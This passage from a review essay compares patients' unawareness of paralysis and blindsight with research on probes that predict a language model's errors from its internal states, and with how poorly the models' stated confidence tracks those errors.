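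A change in the measured criterion may therefore reflect more than a change in how someone answers. But evidence that perceptual criteria exist does not show that GY's perceptual criterion caused his denials. The effect of replacing "see" with "aware" fits Phillips's view better, because the wording of an instruction is more likely to change how people answer than what they experience. Michel and Lau can explain this effect only if "aware" led GY to report some other kind of cue.

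Results with stationary objects are the hardest for Phillips to explain. In the example, d′ should be the same whether researchers calculate it from yes-or-no answers or, with a correction, from forced choices. Azzopardi and Cowey found this for GY with moving objects. With stationary ones, his forced choices showed greater sensitivity than his yes-or-no answers, as if some information were available only for guessing.

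Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that GY's criterion might have been unstable. If the criterion varies between trials, yes-or-no answers become less consistent and sensitivity looks lower than it is, but forced choices are not affected. Phillips accepts this explanation, which requires only one visual signal. Michel and Lau accept that the criterion may have been unstable, but ask why it was unstable only for stationary objects. They answer that GY had no conscious experience of these objects to help him keep it steady. Phillips thinks GY lacked a stock of earlier experiences to compare them with. The instability is equally consistent with both explanations.

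#### Saying where the object was not

Persaud and Cowey (2008) tried to avoid questions about awareness. They showed GY a striped patch in the upper or lower part of his blind field and asked him to say where it was *not*. When the patch was easy to make out, he wrongly chose its actual position on 62% of trials, almost as often as when asked where it was (64%). They concluded that the information was unconscious, because otherwise he would have used it to give the opposite answer.

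Phillips suggests that GY went on choosing the position with the stronger signal and reversed his answer only when he was confident that he had seen the patch. With such a strict criterion, he would hardly ever have reversed it. This fits the figures, but the strategy would have been odd, because GY could have done better by reversing every guess. The result is also puzzling if the information was unconscious, because it isn't obvious why GY could use it to make a deliberate choice but not to choose the other option.

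#### Later replies

More recent work has extended the dispute to healthy people. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested people who were attending to something else when an unexpected object appeared. Those who said they had noticed nothing were still sensitive to some of the object's features. This supports Phillips's warning, since people who answer "no" have evidently still taken in some information about the object, but it doesn't show that the information was conscious.

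Michel argues in *How (Not) to Underestimate Unconscious Perception* that the opposite mistake is also common, because many procedures set such a high standard for calling perception unconscious that they would miss it if it existed. In a later commentary, *Better Methods Won't Achieve Consensus*, Phillips doubts that better measurements alone can settle the matter, because researchers disagree about how sensitivity and criterion relate to consciousness.

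That seems right about whether GY experienced nothing at all. It is less of a problem for the narrower claim that his reports fell far short of his performance. Both sides accept that claim, and it is enough to make blindsight a case in which a patient uses information without fully reporting it.

### Knowing about a stimulus and knowing about a deficit

These disorders are an imperfect model for the denial of paralysis. People with face blindness or blindsight usually know that they have a deficit. The blindsight patient GY said, "I've lost all the vision to my right." He had covert knowledge of a flash or a moving spot, whereas people who deny their paralysis would need covert knowledge of the deficit itself, which is a lasting fact about themselves.

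GY could also do more than he said he could, whereas a person who denies a paralysis can do less than they say. GY's success at guessing therefore does not show that the brain can register a loss of ability that the person cannot report.

A closer comparison is Anton's syndrome, in which people blinded by brain damage deny that they are blind. Langer and Bogousslavsky recount Seneca's description, about 2,000 years old, of a woman who suddenly lost her sight. She did not know that she was blind, and kept asking her keeper to take her elsewhere because the house was dark. She had evidently noticed that she couldn't see, but she openly reported this as darkness in the house, so her case does not show hidden knowledge of blindness. It would be a better case if she had insisted that she could see perfectly well while feeling her way along the walls.

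Signal detection theory can still help explain denial of paralysis. Some patients may have a faint sense that something is wrong with the arm but need much stronger evidence before they will say so. This could explain why some patients overrated their abilities on the VATAm but did well on the Errand Choice Test, since a strict criterion for admitting a deficit can affect self-ratings but has much less effect on a choice between two tasks.

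Caution is a less natural explanation for patients who insist that the arm has just moved, because they are confidently claiming something that did not happen. An examiner could ask these patients to try twice to raise the left arm, and lift it from below during only one attempt. Patients who said that it had moved both times would then have to choose the attempt in which it had moved more. If they reliably chose the assisted attempt, they would have information about the failed movement that their denial left out, though the choice alone wouldn't show whether they were conscious of it.

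## Models of awareness as graded or made of several parts

In face blindness and blindsight, information can affect what patients do without affecting what they report. Schacter (1990), in *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness*, built a general model of awareness on cases like these, and others have proposed several alternatives. We can compare the models by tracing where the information that a paralysed arm has failed to move stops in each.

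### A disconnected awareness system

Schacter's model has one awareness system, which makes information conscious, and many modules that each process one kind of information, such as words, concepts or places. When a module's output reaches the awareness system, the person becomes conscious of that information. The output can also go directly to the systems that control speech and movement and change what the person does without awareness. A patient who lost only the link to the awareness system would be left with implicit knowledge.

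The damage has to affect the link between the awareness system and one particular module. A fault in the awareness system itself should make it hard for patients to become aware of anything, but people who no longer consciously recognise faces can usually still read.

Schacter uses the same disconnection to explain why patients might not notice a deficit. In his model, most modules are quiet most of the time, and only strong outputs reach the awareness system. A damaged module that has lost its connection sends nothing, just like a healthy module at rest, so nothing alerts the patient to the damage. In the case of paralysis, the information that the arm stayed still would stay in the module that handles movement, where it could change how the patient picks up a tray but not what the patient says about the arm.

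A disconnection would explain why a patient fails to report a problem, but not why some patients insist that the arm has just moved. The model also says that a disconnection causes both implicit knowledge and unawareness of the deficit, so patients who have implicit knowledge because of a disconnection should also be unaware of their deficit. This seems to be wrong. Schacter thought that face blindness provided the best evidence of a disconnection, yet people with face blindness usually know that they have it. They may have worked it out from repeatedly failing to recognise their friends, but then people who deny their paralysis should be able to work it out too, since their failures are even more obvious.

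Schacter himself doubted that the evidence required a disconnection. Much of it came from people with amnesia. People who have recently read the word "table" are more likely to complete "tab" as "table", even if they have amnesia and don't remember reading it. They may have lost the record of when and where they saw the word but still find it easier to bring to mind. This explanation doesn't require anything to be cut off from awareness. Similarly, a patient who denies being paralysed but has felt a tray tip may hold the next one differently without any hidden record of the paralysis.

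K.C., an amnesic patient, learned to operate and program a computer, although at each session he did not remember ever having used one. Yet he largely knew that his memory was bad. So patients can have implicit knowledge while being aware of their deficit, and implicit knowledge and unawareness of a deficit probably have different causes, at least in amnesia.

### The pyramid and its revision

Crosson, Barco and colleagues (1989), in *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation*, were interested in how patients compensate for their deficits. They distinguished three types of awareness:

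- intellectual awareness: knowing that one has a deficit
- emergent awareness: noticing a problem while it is happening
- anticipatory awareness: foreseeing that a problem will arise

Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026), in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, explain that the levels of awareness form a pyramid, with intellectual awareness at the bottom, and that each level requires the ones below it. A patient who does not know about their paralysis should therefore be unable to recognise a failed movement as a problem when it happens.

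This seems backwards for a sudden deficit, because people normally discover such a deficit by failing at something. Schacter mentions a patient of Evans's who suddenly lost his memory in the bath and at once asked whether he was going mad. He noticed the problem with no chance to learn about it beforehand.

Toglia and Kirk (2000) replaced the pyramid model with two parts that influence each other. The first is what people know and believe about their abilities before they start a task. The second, often called online awareness, arises during the task, when they judge how demanding it is and notice their mistakes. Online awareness does not depend on accurate knowledge, and it varies with how familiar and difficult the task is. A patient could therefore notice that their arm had not moved without changing their general belief about what it can do.

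The revised model fits patients' inconsistency better, but it is harder to refute. If awareness can change with the task, the setting and the patient's beliefs, almost any pattern of results is compatible with the model. *Revisiting the dynamic comprehensive model of self-awareness* (2022) found 54 studies related to the model, half of which dealt with the relationship between general and online awareness.

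There is some direct evidence against the pyramid. *Levels of self-awareness after acute brain injury* (2001) compared patients' judgements of their abilities with clinicians' ratings of what the patients did, and found no statistical support for a hierarchy among the three types of awareness. However, poor measures could hide a real hierarchy, and the paper concluded that researchers needed better ways to define and measure the three types.

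### Comparators and a personal database

Agnew and Morris developed the Cognitive Awareness Model, which Morris later revised with Mograbi, to explain why people with Alzheimer's disease are often unaware of their deficits. In this model, people store knowledge of their own abilities in a "personal database". When they do something, a comparator checks the result against the database. If the two don't match, it signals the mismatch to what *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)* calls the Metacognitive Awareness System, which produces the conscious sense of having failed. Memory then updates the database, so the person expects the failure next time.

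The information can stop at two main points. In executive anosognosia, the comparator is damaged, so the patient never notices that the arm stayed still. It is called executive because the comparator is part of the brain's system for controlling thought and action. In mnemonic anosognosia, the comparator works but memory does not, so the patient notices the failure and then goes back to the old belief.

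A man with early Alzheimer's disease who played golf with Schacter is an example of the second kind. Just after they left a green, Schacter asked him where he had hit his putts. The man could not remember, and said in a shocked voice that his memory must be "a complete mess". A few minutes later, he had forgotten the incident and said that his memory problem was slight and nothing to worry about.

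According to *Anosognosia in dementia with Lewy bodies*, the comparison takes place in separate modules for domains such as movement and vision. Some of these comparators may fail while others work, which would explain why a patient can know about one deficit and deny another.

Morris and Mograbi's version also has an implicit route that lets the comparator's output affect emotions and behaviour without passing through the awareness system. This would explain why failure affected the facial expressions and moods of patients with Alzheimer's disease who misjudged their performance. A patient who denies a deficit but grips a tray near the middle would have an intact comparator, and the information would be lost somewhere between the comparator and awareness.

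*The adamant adherence to a prior belief*, a 2025 paper mainly about anorexia, suggests that some patients deny their paralysis but agree to use a wheelchair because information does not pass from working memory to long-term memory. But such a failure should make patients admit the paralysis at one moment and deny it later. It does not explain how they can deny the paralysis and accept the wheelchair at the same time, which requires something like the implicit route.

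The evidence for the model outside Alzheimer's disease is also thin. Sigala and colleagues point out that a review applying it to three conditions relied on eight studies of Alzheimer's disease but only one of frontotemporal dementia and one clinical case of acquired brain injury. In 12 of 15 studies of traumatic brain injury, poor self-awareness was related to poor executive function. The model can explain the three exceptions by attributing those patients' unawareness to impaired memory, but then such correlations can hardly provide evidence against it.

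### Signals too weak to change a belief

Fotopoulou has proposed two related explanations. The earlier one is that the insula fails to turn signals from the paralysed side into something the patient can feel. According to *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*, such signals are thought to move from the back of the insula to the front, combining with information from limbic and frontal areas before they become conscious feelings. On this explanation, signals about the failed movement stop partway along this route.

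Fotopoulou's later account uses predictive coding, a theory in which the brain predicts its input and revises its beliefs when the predictions are wrong. It revises a belief more when it treats the new information as more precise, or reliable. Evidence of a failed movement may therefore reach the brain but be given too little weight to change the belief that the arm works. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* suggests that damage to the basal ganglia could cause this by depleting dopamine, which may help to set that weight.

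A simple form of the rule is:

new belief = old belief + w × (observed performance − old belief)

The weight w, which is between 0 and 1, is the precision of the observation divided by the sum of the precisions of the observation and the old belief. Suppose a patient rates their ability to put on gloves at 8 out of 10, tries, and rates the attempt at 2. If the old belief and the observation are equally precise, w is 0.5 and the new rating should be 5. If the old belief is four times as precise, w is 0.2 and the new rating should be 6.8, which means the patient has noticed the failure but learned little from it.

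Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, tested this account on 11 patients who denied their paralysis and 15 who knew about it. Patients rated how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on gloves or buttoning a shirt. They then had up to a minute to try it, rated how well they had done, and immediately rated their ability again. They did this once with an object on their right and once with a different object on their left, the side that neglect affects most.

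Most of the deniers gave themselves much lower ratings after the attempt, so they had noticed the failure, and the drop was similar on both sides. Their final ratings stayed close to what they had just observed when the object was on the right, but rose again when it was on the left (p = 0.003), where only three patients kept their ratings close to it.

A broken comparator does not easily explain this result, because the deniers noticed that they had failed. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, because the final question came straight after they rated the attempt. The result fits Fotopoulou's idea that patients can register a failure without giving it much weight. However, the difference between the two sides was only just significant (p = 0.040), and each patient made only one attempt on each side.

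Applying the formula was less successful. Kirsch and colleagues used patients' stated confidence in their ratings and the severity of their neglect as two stand-ins for precision. On the left, neglect predicted the final ratings better than stated confidence did (p = 0.008). But each patient had only one neglect score, so the formula gave failures on the left and right the same weight and can't explain why patients learned less from failures on the left.

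### What degrees and components predict

The claims that awareness comes in degrees and that it has several components are independent, though researchers often treat them as one. Awareness might be a single ability that patients have more or less of, or it might consist of several abilities, each of which could also come in degrees.

If awareness has only one scale, each patient has a certain amount of it and each test requires a certain amount. Suppose that three tests require 20, 50 and 80 points. A patient with 60 points passes the first two and fails the third. Nobody can pass a harder test but fail an easier one, so only four of the eight possible combinations of passes and failures can occur. Patients who get worse should fail the hardest test first, and those who recover should pass it last. Scores on different tests should also tend to rise and fall together.

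The pyramid's levels are different abilities, but it also allows only four combinations: none of them, only intellectual awareness, intellectual and emergent awareness, or all three. The order of loss therefore can't distinguish a pyramid from a single scale. Two patients who each had an ability the other lacked would count against both models.

If the components are independent, all eight combinations can occur, patients can lose the abilities in any order, and scores on different components should be uncorrelated. Components can also be separate but correlated, for example because the same stroke often damages more than one. All eight combinations can then still occur, but some will be more common than others.

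The Cognitive Awareness Model predicts a different order from the pyramid. Patients have to notice a failure before they can learn from it, so they can have emergent awareness without lasting knowledge of the deficit. They could still learn of it another way, such as by believing a doctor.

### Testing the predictions on patients

The Bisiach scale rates patients who admit the paralysis after trying to clap as less severely affected than those who claim to have clapped. Bottini and colleagues suggest that the two groups may instead have different problems. Patients who claim to have clapped may have lost the ability to compare an intended movement with the actual one, while those who admit the paralysis can still compare the two but start with an outdated belief from before the stroke.

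One patient became more aware of the paralysis after researchers applied a weak electric current over the right premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. Awareness improved only when the patient attempted an action with open eyes. The patient still denied the paralysis with closed eyes and for actions not attempted. This looks like an improvement in online awareness alone. But trying to move the arm while watching it is also the easiest way to discover that it is paralysed, so a slight improvement on a single scale of awareness could produce the same pattern.

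Opposite patterns are therefore much better evidence. *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* describes a proposed continuum of unawareness. At the mild end, patients report their deficits but are unconcerned and behave inappropriately for their condition; at the severe end, they deny them completely. If this were a single scale, patients who deny their deficits should also behave inappropriately. Patients who deny their paralysis but lift a tray by the middle do not fit this, because they have the severe problem without the mild one. Patients who admit that they are paralysed and then try to walk show the reverse pattern.

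Moro and colleagues found a correlation of -0.68 between implicit and emergent awareness, which is another problem for a single scale. Two measures of the same ability should correlate positively, and random errors can weaken that correlation but do not tend to reverse it. Studying only deniers could also weaken it, because they differ less from one another than stroke patients in general do. If the true correlation were zero, a group of 12 would produce one this strong in either direction only about 1.5% of the time. Independent components should not correlate negatively either, so the result suggests that the two kinds of awareness affect each other, perhaps because patients who compensate well have fewer failures to notice.

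The deniers in the same study who recognised their problem when asked to act are hard to fit into the pyramid. They had emergent awareness, and in some cases anticipatory awareness, without knowing in general that they were paralysed. Beccherle and colleagues define intellectual awareness more loosely, as a general recognition that one has had a stroke and may have deficits because of it. Many deniers recognise this, so the looser definition would reconcile the pyramid with these cases. But it would also make the bottom level almost irrelevant to whether patients know their arm is paralysed.

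Patients with other brain injuries often show the opposite pattern. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026), a broad review, reports that after traumatic brain injury, intellectual awareness is often relatively well preserved, while emergent and anticipatory awareness are markedly impaired. This finding alone fits the pyramid, because the impaired levels are the higher ones. Together with deniers who notice their failures but do not otherwise know about their paralysis, it looks like a double dissociation, although the two groups have different disorders and took different tests.

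The review by Sigala and colleagues has more direct evidence. In patients with frontal lobe damage, awareness of errors during a task was not significantly correlated with general awareness of their abilities. The review also describes patients who say they should not drive but, according to their families, keep asking for the car keys. A clinician who relied only on an interview would count these patients as aware.

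Sigala and colleagues suggest why awareness during a task may not last. Cells in the prefrontal cortex adapt to represent whatever the current task requires, so they may represent a person's own performance only when the task calls for it. Predictive coding would then determine how much that information changes the person's beliefs. Nobody has tested this combined theory directly in people with brain injuries.

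### How one ability can look like several

Opposite patterns can also arise by chance. Suppose that awareness is a single ability, that 50 of 100 patients have it, and that a spoken test and a practical test each misclassify 15% of patients at random. About 13 patients would then fail only the spoken test, and about 13 would fail only the practical one. In the MUNA study, which analysed results from 100 of the 131 patients tested, 14 deniers passed the practical items and 12 patients who acknowledged their paralysis failed them. A single ability and two moderately unreliable tests could produce these numbers. If each test misclassified only 5% of patients, about five patients would show each pattern.

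The MUNA study also found separate components, with scores that did not correlate with one another. Standard principal component analysis produces uncorrelated components from any data, so this is weak evidence that the components are independent. In these patients, denial and failure on the practical items were in fact correlated, at about 0.48 when each is scored as pass or fail. The grouping of the items is more informative, because random error would not make the practical items resemble one another more than they resemble the spoken ones, though their similar format might.

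Sigala and colleagues report that questionnaires, interviews, performance tests and clinicians' ratings of self-awareness after brain injury correlate only moderately. They infer that the measures capture partly different things, which is plausible, but random error could also explain the result. Two tests that measure exactly the same ability will correlate at only about 0.6 if each has a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means no random error.

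Tests can also differ in difficulty. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, found 15 large studies of unawareness of paralysis but only seven of unawareness of neglect. He thinks this is because an examiner can see paralysis immediately but needs special tests to detect neglect. Neglect is probably harder for patients to notice as well. If so, a patient could admit the paralysis but deny the neglect without having a separate system for awareness of each, because a single ability could be enough to notice only the paralysis.

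If one test is harder than the other by the same amount for every patient, the difference in difficulty can produce dissociations in only one direction. Dissociations in both directions can arise if some patients find one test harder and others find the other harder, for reasons unrelated to awareness. For example, neglect could make it harder to find the middle of a tray, while poor verbal reasoning could make it harder to answer questions about the arm. In a group of 12, a few such patients could account for most of the dissociations.

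Changing one kind of awareness and measuring the other avoids some of these problems. The experiment by Kirsch and colleagues came close to this, because failing at the task changed the deniers' judgements of what they had just done more than their judgements of what they could do. Sigala and colleagues describe a similar result for executive function, the control of thought and action, which includes the monitoring that the Cognitive Awareness Model relies on. A training programme for 98 people with traumatic brain injury improved their executive function but not their self-awareness.

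The evidence makes a single scale of awareness unlikely, mainly because of the negative correlation and the patients with opposite patterns, but it does not show that the components are independent. Researchers could check this by giving a larger group of patients who deny their paralysis several spoken and practical tests, on two separate days while their denial is stable. The tests would need to be about equally hard for patients with similar neglect who know they are paralysed.

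## Predicting a language model's errors from its internal states

Researchers who study patients have to infer what the brain has registered from behavior, such as how a patient grips an object or how slowly they answer. With a language model, researchers can examine the internal states directly and train a probe to predict from them whether an answer will be wrong.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) describes two early versions of the idea. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained some of Anthropic's models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The estimates were fairly good, but worse on new kinds of task. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a separate classifier on a model's internal states to tell true statements from false ones.

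### How to build a probe

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They gave each model tens of thousands of trivia questions and saved its internal state at the last token of each question, before it began to answer. They then grouped these states by whether the model went on to answer correctly.

They averaged each group and subtracted the "wrong" average from the "right" one. The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible internal states. The score for a new question is

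score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

where h is the internal state for that question, m is the midpoint between the two averages, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A positive score means that the new state is closer to the "right" average than to the "wrong" one.

Suppose that an internal state has only two numbers, rather than the thousands in a real model. The states for two questions that the model answered correctly are (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6). The states for two that it answered incorrectly are (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages, w, is (3, 4), which has length 5, and their midpoint is (3.5, 4). A new question with the state (4, 6) scores (0.5 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 1.9, so the probe predicts a correct answer. For a question with the state (2, 3), the score is −1.7, and the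 probe predicts an incorrect answer.

Other researchers fit the weights by logistic regression, which adjusts them to predict the marks as well as possible. The simpler method needs little data. 160 questions were enough for a fairly good probe, and about 2,600 worked as well as 48,540.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. In all six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, probes on early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle layers. The best of many layers can score well by luck, so the team chose the layer using 10,000 questions that they did not use again.

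Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal also depends on the token and is strongest at the words that carry the answer. If a model writes that the capital of South Carolina is Columbia, a hub for government and culture, the best place to probe is "Columbia".

### Probes against the models' own judgements

The AUROCs that Agolli cites, 0.85 for a probe and 0.74 for the model's own verdict, come from Orgad and colleagues. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The probe's advantage there was modest, but it was much larger on a set of mathematics questions and on Winobias, a test built around gender stereotypes.

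The 0.74 verdict comes from P(True), a method in which the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". The comparison is therefore between two numbers that researchers extract from the model, and it doesn't show how confident the model would have sounded in words.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did use stated confidence. They asked each model for its chance of answering a question correctly, from 0 to 100%, and compared this with a probe trained only on trivia. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Averaged over the six, the AUROCs were:

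| Questions | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Stated confidence beat the probe in only three of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. Two of those were on GSM8K, where neither method was much better than chance. The third was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence reached 0.91 and the probe 0.84.

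These gaps probably exaggerate how much the models fail to report. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 on four of the six datasets, as it would if the model gave nearly the same number every time. This version of the model had no instruction training, so these scores may only show that it was bad at answering questions about itself.

Some models also replied "I don't know", although the prompt told them to give an answer. The researchers marked these replies as wrong, and the replies had the lowest probe scores. So some of the probe's measured success comes from predicting failures that the model openly admits rather than denies.

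Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* by excluding refusals. They studied 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. In the main results for two of these models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, probes scored between 0.70 and 0.89, while P(True) scored between 0.45 and 0.58, close to chance. But these two models also lacked instruction training, so it isn't surprising that they judged their own answers badly.

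Luo and colleagues also measured confidence by the lowest probability that the model had assigned to any token of its answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous people and things, this did almost as well as the probe for Llama-3-8B (0.85 against 0.89) and equally well for Mistral (0.87). On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it scored only 0.61 and 0.68, against 0.82 and 0.83 for the probe. So on some questions, the probabilities of the model's own words contain nearly everything that the probe finds, and a good part of the gap comes from asking the model the wrong way.

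In these three studies, the gap on trivia was smallest, at 0.11 or 0.12, for the three models whose own judgements were most accurate. It reached 0.2 or 0.3 mainly when the model's own judgement was little better than a guess. I therefore expect a moderate gap in a model that assesses itself reasonably well, though I am basing this on only three models.

### How much the question gives away

A classifier can predict a model's errors without access to the model's internal states. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained one on the text of the questions and whether the model had answered each correctly. On new trivia questions, it beat the probe for five of the six models. Obscure questions are hard for almost any model, and a classifier can learn to recognize them.

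The text classifier and the probe were both trained only on trivia. The classifier did worse when the subject changed, and for every model the probe outperformed it on cities, birth years and arithmetic. The internal states must therefore contain information about the model's competence that this classifier could not get from the wording of the question. The comparison does not show whether that information is about error or only about the model's confidence in its answer.

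The probe's success on new subjects is also more limited than the AUROCs suggest, because an AUROC measures how well the probe ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong, not how well it classifies each answer as right or wrong. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe ranked answers to the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.84. But when the researchers used a cut-off chosen on trivia to predict which of these answers would be right, the accuracy was only 50%. It rose to 77% when they fitted both the probe and the cut-off to city questions.

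*LLMs Know More Than They Show* also reports that error predictors trained on one kind of task transfer poorly to other kinds. Models may have several internal signals of an upcoming mistake, each applying to a certain kind of question, rather than a single one.

### Models that reason before they answer

A probe that uses only the question cannot take account of what happens while a model works through a problem. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested how well such probes predict the success of seven models, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, on school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding tasks.

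Probes trained on mathematics did much better than the trivia probes had done on GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their AUROC averaged 0.84 over three sets of mathematics problems. So the internal states do contain information about mathematical errors, but a direction learned from trivia doesn't pick it up.

The most interesting results are for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high effort. It answered each problem five times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer.

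| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe got worse as the model reasoned for longer and solved more problems. A small neural network trained on the same states recovered much of the lost performance at high reasoning effort, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still there but is harder to find with a linear probe.

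I doubt that much can be concluded from these figures. They average three sets of problems, one of which, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30. At high effort the model solved 93.3% of those, which leaves two errors. If a probe ranked one of those two errors at the top instead of the bottom, the average AUROC would change by about 0.17, which is more than the drop from 0.78 to 0.64.

Nearly 3,000 problems from another competition, the AMC, provide a steadier test. The probe predicted how often the model would succeed on each problem. The correlation between its predictions and the actual success rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high, so the decline seems real. But the non-linear probe did not help, and its correlation at high effort was only 0.11.

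Predictions based on the words in the question also declined, from 0.42 to 0.31 and then 0.25. The probe's advantage over them hardly changed, which suggests that much of the decline is unrelated to internal states. When a model solves almost every problem, its few remaining failures may depend on mistakes made partway through its reasoning, which no method applied before the reasoning starts could predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not probe the model during its reasoning, and doing so would be the obvious next step.

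They also trained probes to predict how hard human students had found the AMC problems. For GPT-OSS-20B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.83 or 0.84 with the actual difficulty for students at every level of effort. The model's internal states are evidently a better guide to what people find hard than to where the model itself will fail.

Lugoloobi and colleagues did not ask the models how likely they were to succeed, so their results do not measure a gap between internal states and self-report.

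The strongest commercial models now reason at length, but outsiders largely can't find out whether the same decline occurs in them. All the models in these recent studies are open-weight, which means their developers have published the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can record the internal states. Kadavath and colleagues could study proprietary models because they worked at Anthropic, and they did not release their code. The largest open-weight model that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, with 70 billion parameters, had the most consistent signal, but one model is a poor basis for predicting what happens in much larger ones.

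### Where the signal comes from

A probe applied to an answer might be using the match between question and answer, or something about the answer alone. Luo and colleagues tested this by blocking part of the model's attention, the mechanism that lets it use earlier tokens when it processes later ones. They cut later tokens off from the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's prediction changed.

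The probe's prediction changed for some answers, which the researchers call question-anchored, and stayed the same for others, which they call answer-anchored. When they then removed the question and gave the model only its own answer to read, the probe's predictions for answer-anchored cases barely changed. In those cases, the probe must be responding to something in the answer itself, perhaps how familiar the name is.

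Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to concern better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues infer that models rely on the link between question and answer when they have learned the fact, and on patterns in the answer when they haven't. But blocking the question may simply make the probe classify almost any answer as wrong. Its classification would then change mainly for answers it had first classified as correct, and those would usually be correct.

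Another of their experiments partly rules this out. Using only correct answers, they replaced the subject of each question with one from a different question. The probe's prediction changed much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. So the difference exists even among correct answers, although it may explain less about accuracy than they suggest.

Luo and colleagues also trained a probe to tell which of the two patterns applied to an answer, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.93. They describe this as self-awareness, but in Agolli's terms it shows only that the models contain the information. They then used the predicted pattern to adjust how strongly the answer drew on the question, which raised the AUROC for predicting Llama-3-8B's errors on one dataset from 0.70 to 0.79. An ordinary probe can therefore miss information that a better method would find, so its score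 is best treated as a minimum estimate of what the model contains.

### When the right answer can be decoded too

Predicting that an answer is wrong is easier than finding the right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the right answer in the internal states of models that had just failed to give it. They gave 500 PopQA questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

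Their probe scored the first token of the right answer against up to eight decoys, taken from the answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about someone's birthplace, the decoys would be other birthplaces. The right token scored higher than every decoy in 27% to 31% of the failures, depending on the model. A control probe trained with randomly chosen "right" answers did so in 10% to 15%, about the rate expected from picking one of nine candidates at random.

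This resembles forced choice in blindsight, except that the choice comes from the probe instead of the model. The result also depends on the decoding method. Two other ways of decoding the right token succeeded at broadly similar rates, but often on different failures, and only 10% to 16% of failures passed all three tests. Ruscio and Thompson decline to call this belief.

They then altered the model's final internal state so that it supported the right first token as strongly as it typically did when the model succeeded. That token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size. But the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38%. The edit also required knowing the right answer in advance, so it shows what was enough to change the first token, not that the model was close to producing it.

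Ruscio and Thompson matched failures by how far the right token had fallen behind. In all eight models, the edit worked less often when the answer was decodable than when it wasn't, though the difference was clear in only five. This counts against the idea that a decodable answer is on the tip of the model's tongue, since those failures should then have been the easiest to repair.

Changing the format of the prompt provides better evidence that a model has learned a fact it fails to state. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 questions that it answered correctly in one format but not in another. They copied the internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one, about three quarters of the way through the layers, and let the model finish. This made the right token the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying a state from a different question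 did so in at most 12% of cases.

A model can have learned the answer and still fail to produce it because of the question's layout. It can fail to recall a fact in this way without having any information that its answer is wrong. Ruscio and Thompson did not measure the models' confidence in their wrong answers, and a model that named the wrong city might have said it was guessing if asked.

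## Whether the internal signal tracks error or the model's own opinion

A probe picks up anything that tends to accompany right answers, such as easy questions, familiar subjects or high model confidence. It could therefore predict errors well even if nothing in the model marked the answer itself as wrong. That would weaken the comparison with patients who deny a paralysis. The comparison depends on cases where the model is confident but wrong, and in those cases the probe might also classify the answer as right.

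### Difficulty that another model can detect

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, checked for the effect of difficulty by using probes on one model's internal states to predict another model's errors. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and recorded the states at the end of each question. If a model's states contain information about its competence that other models' states lack, a probe on its own states should predict its errors better than a probe on another model's. The models' own states gave no advantage on mathematics, and only Gemma's gave a clear advantage on factual questions.

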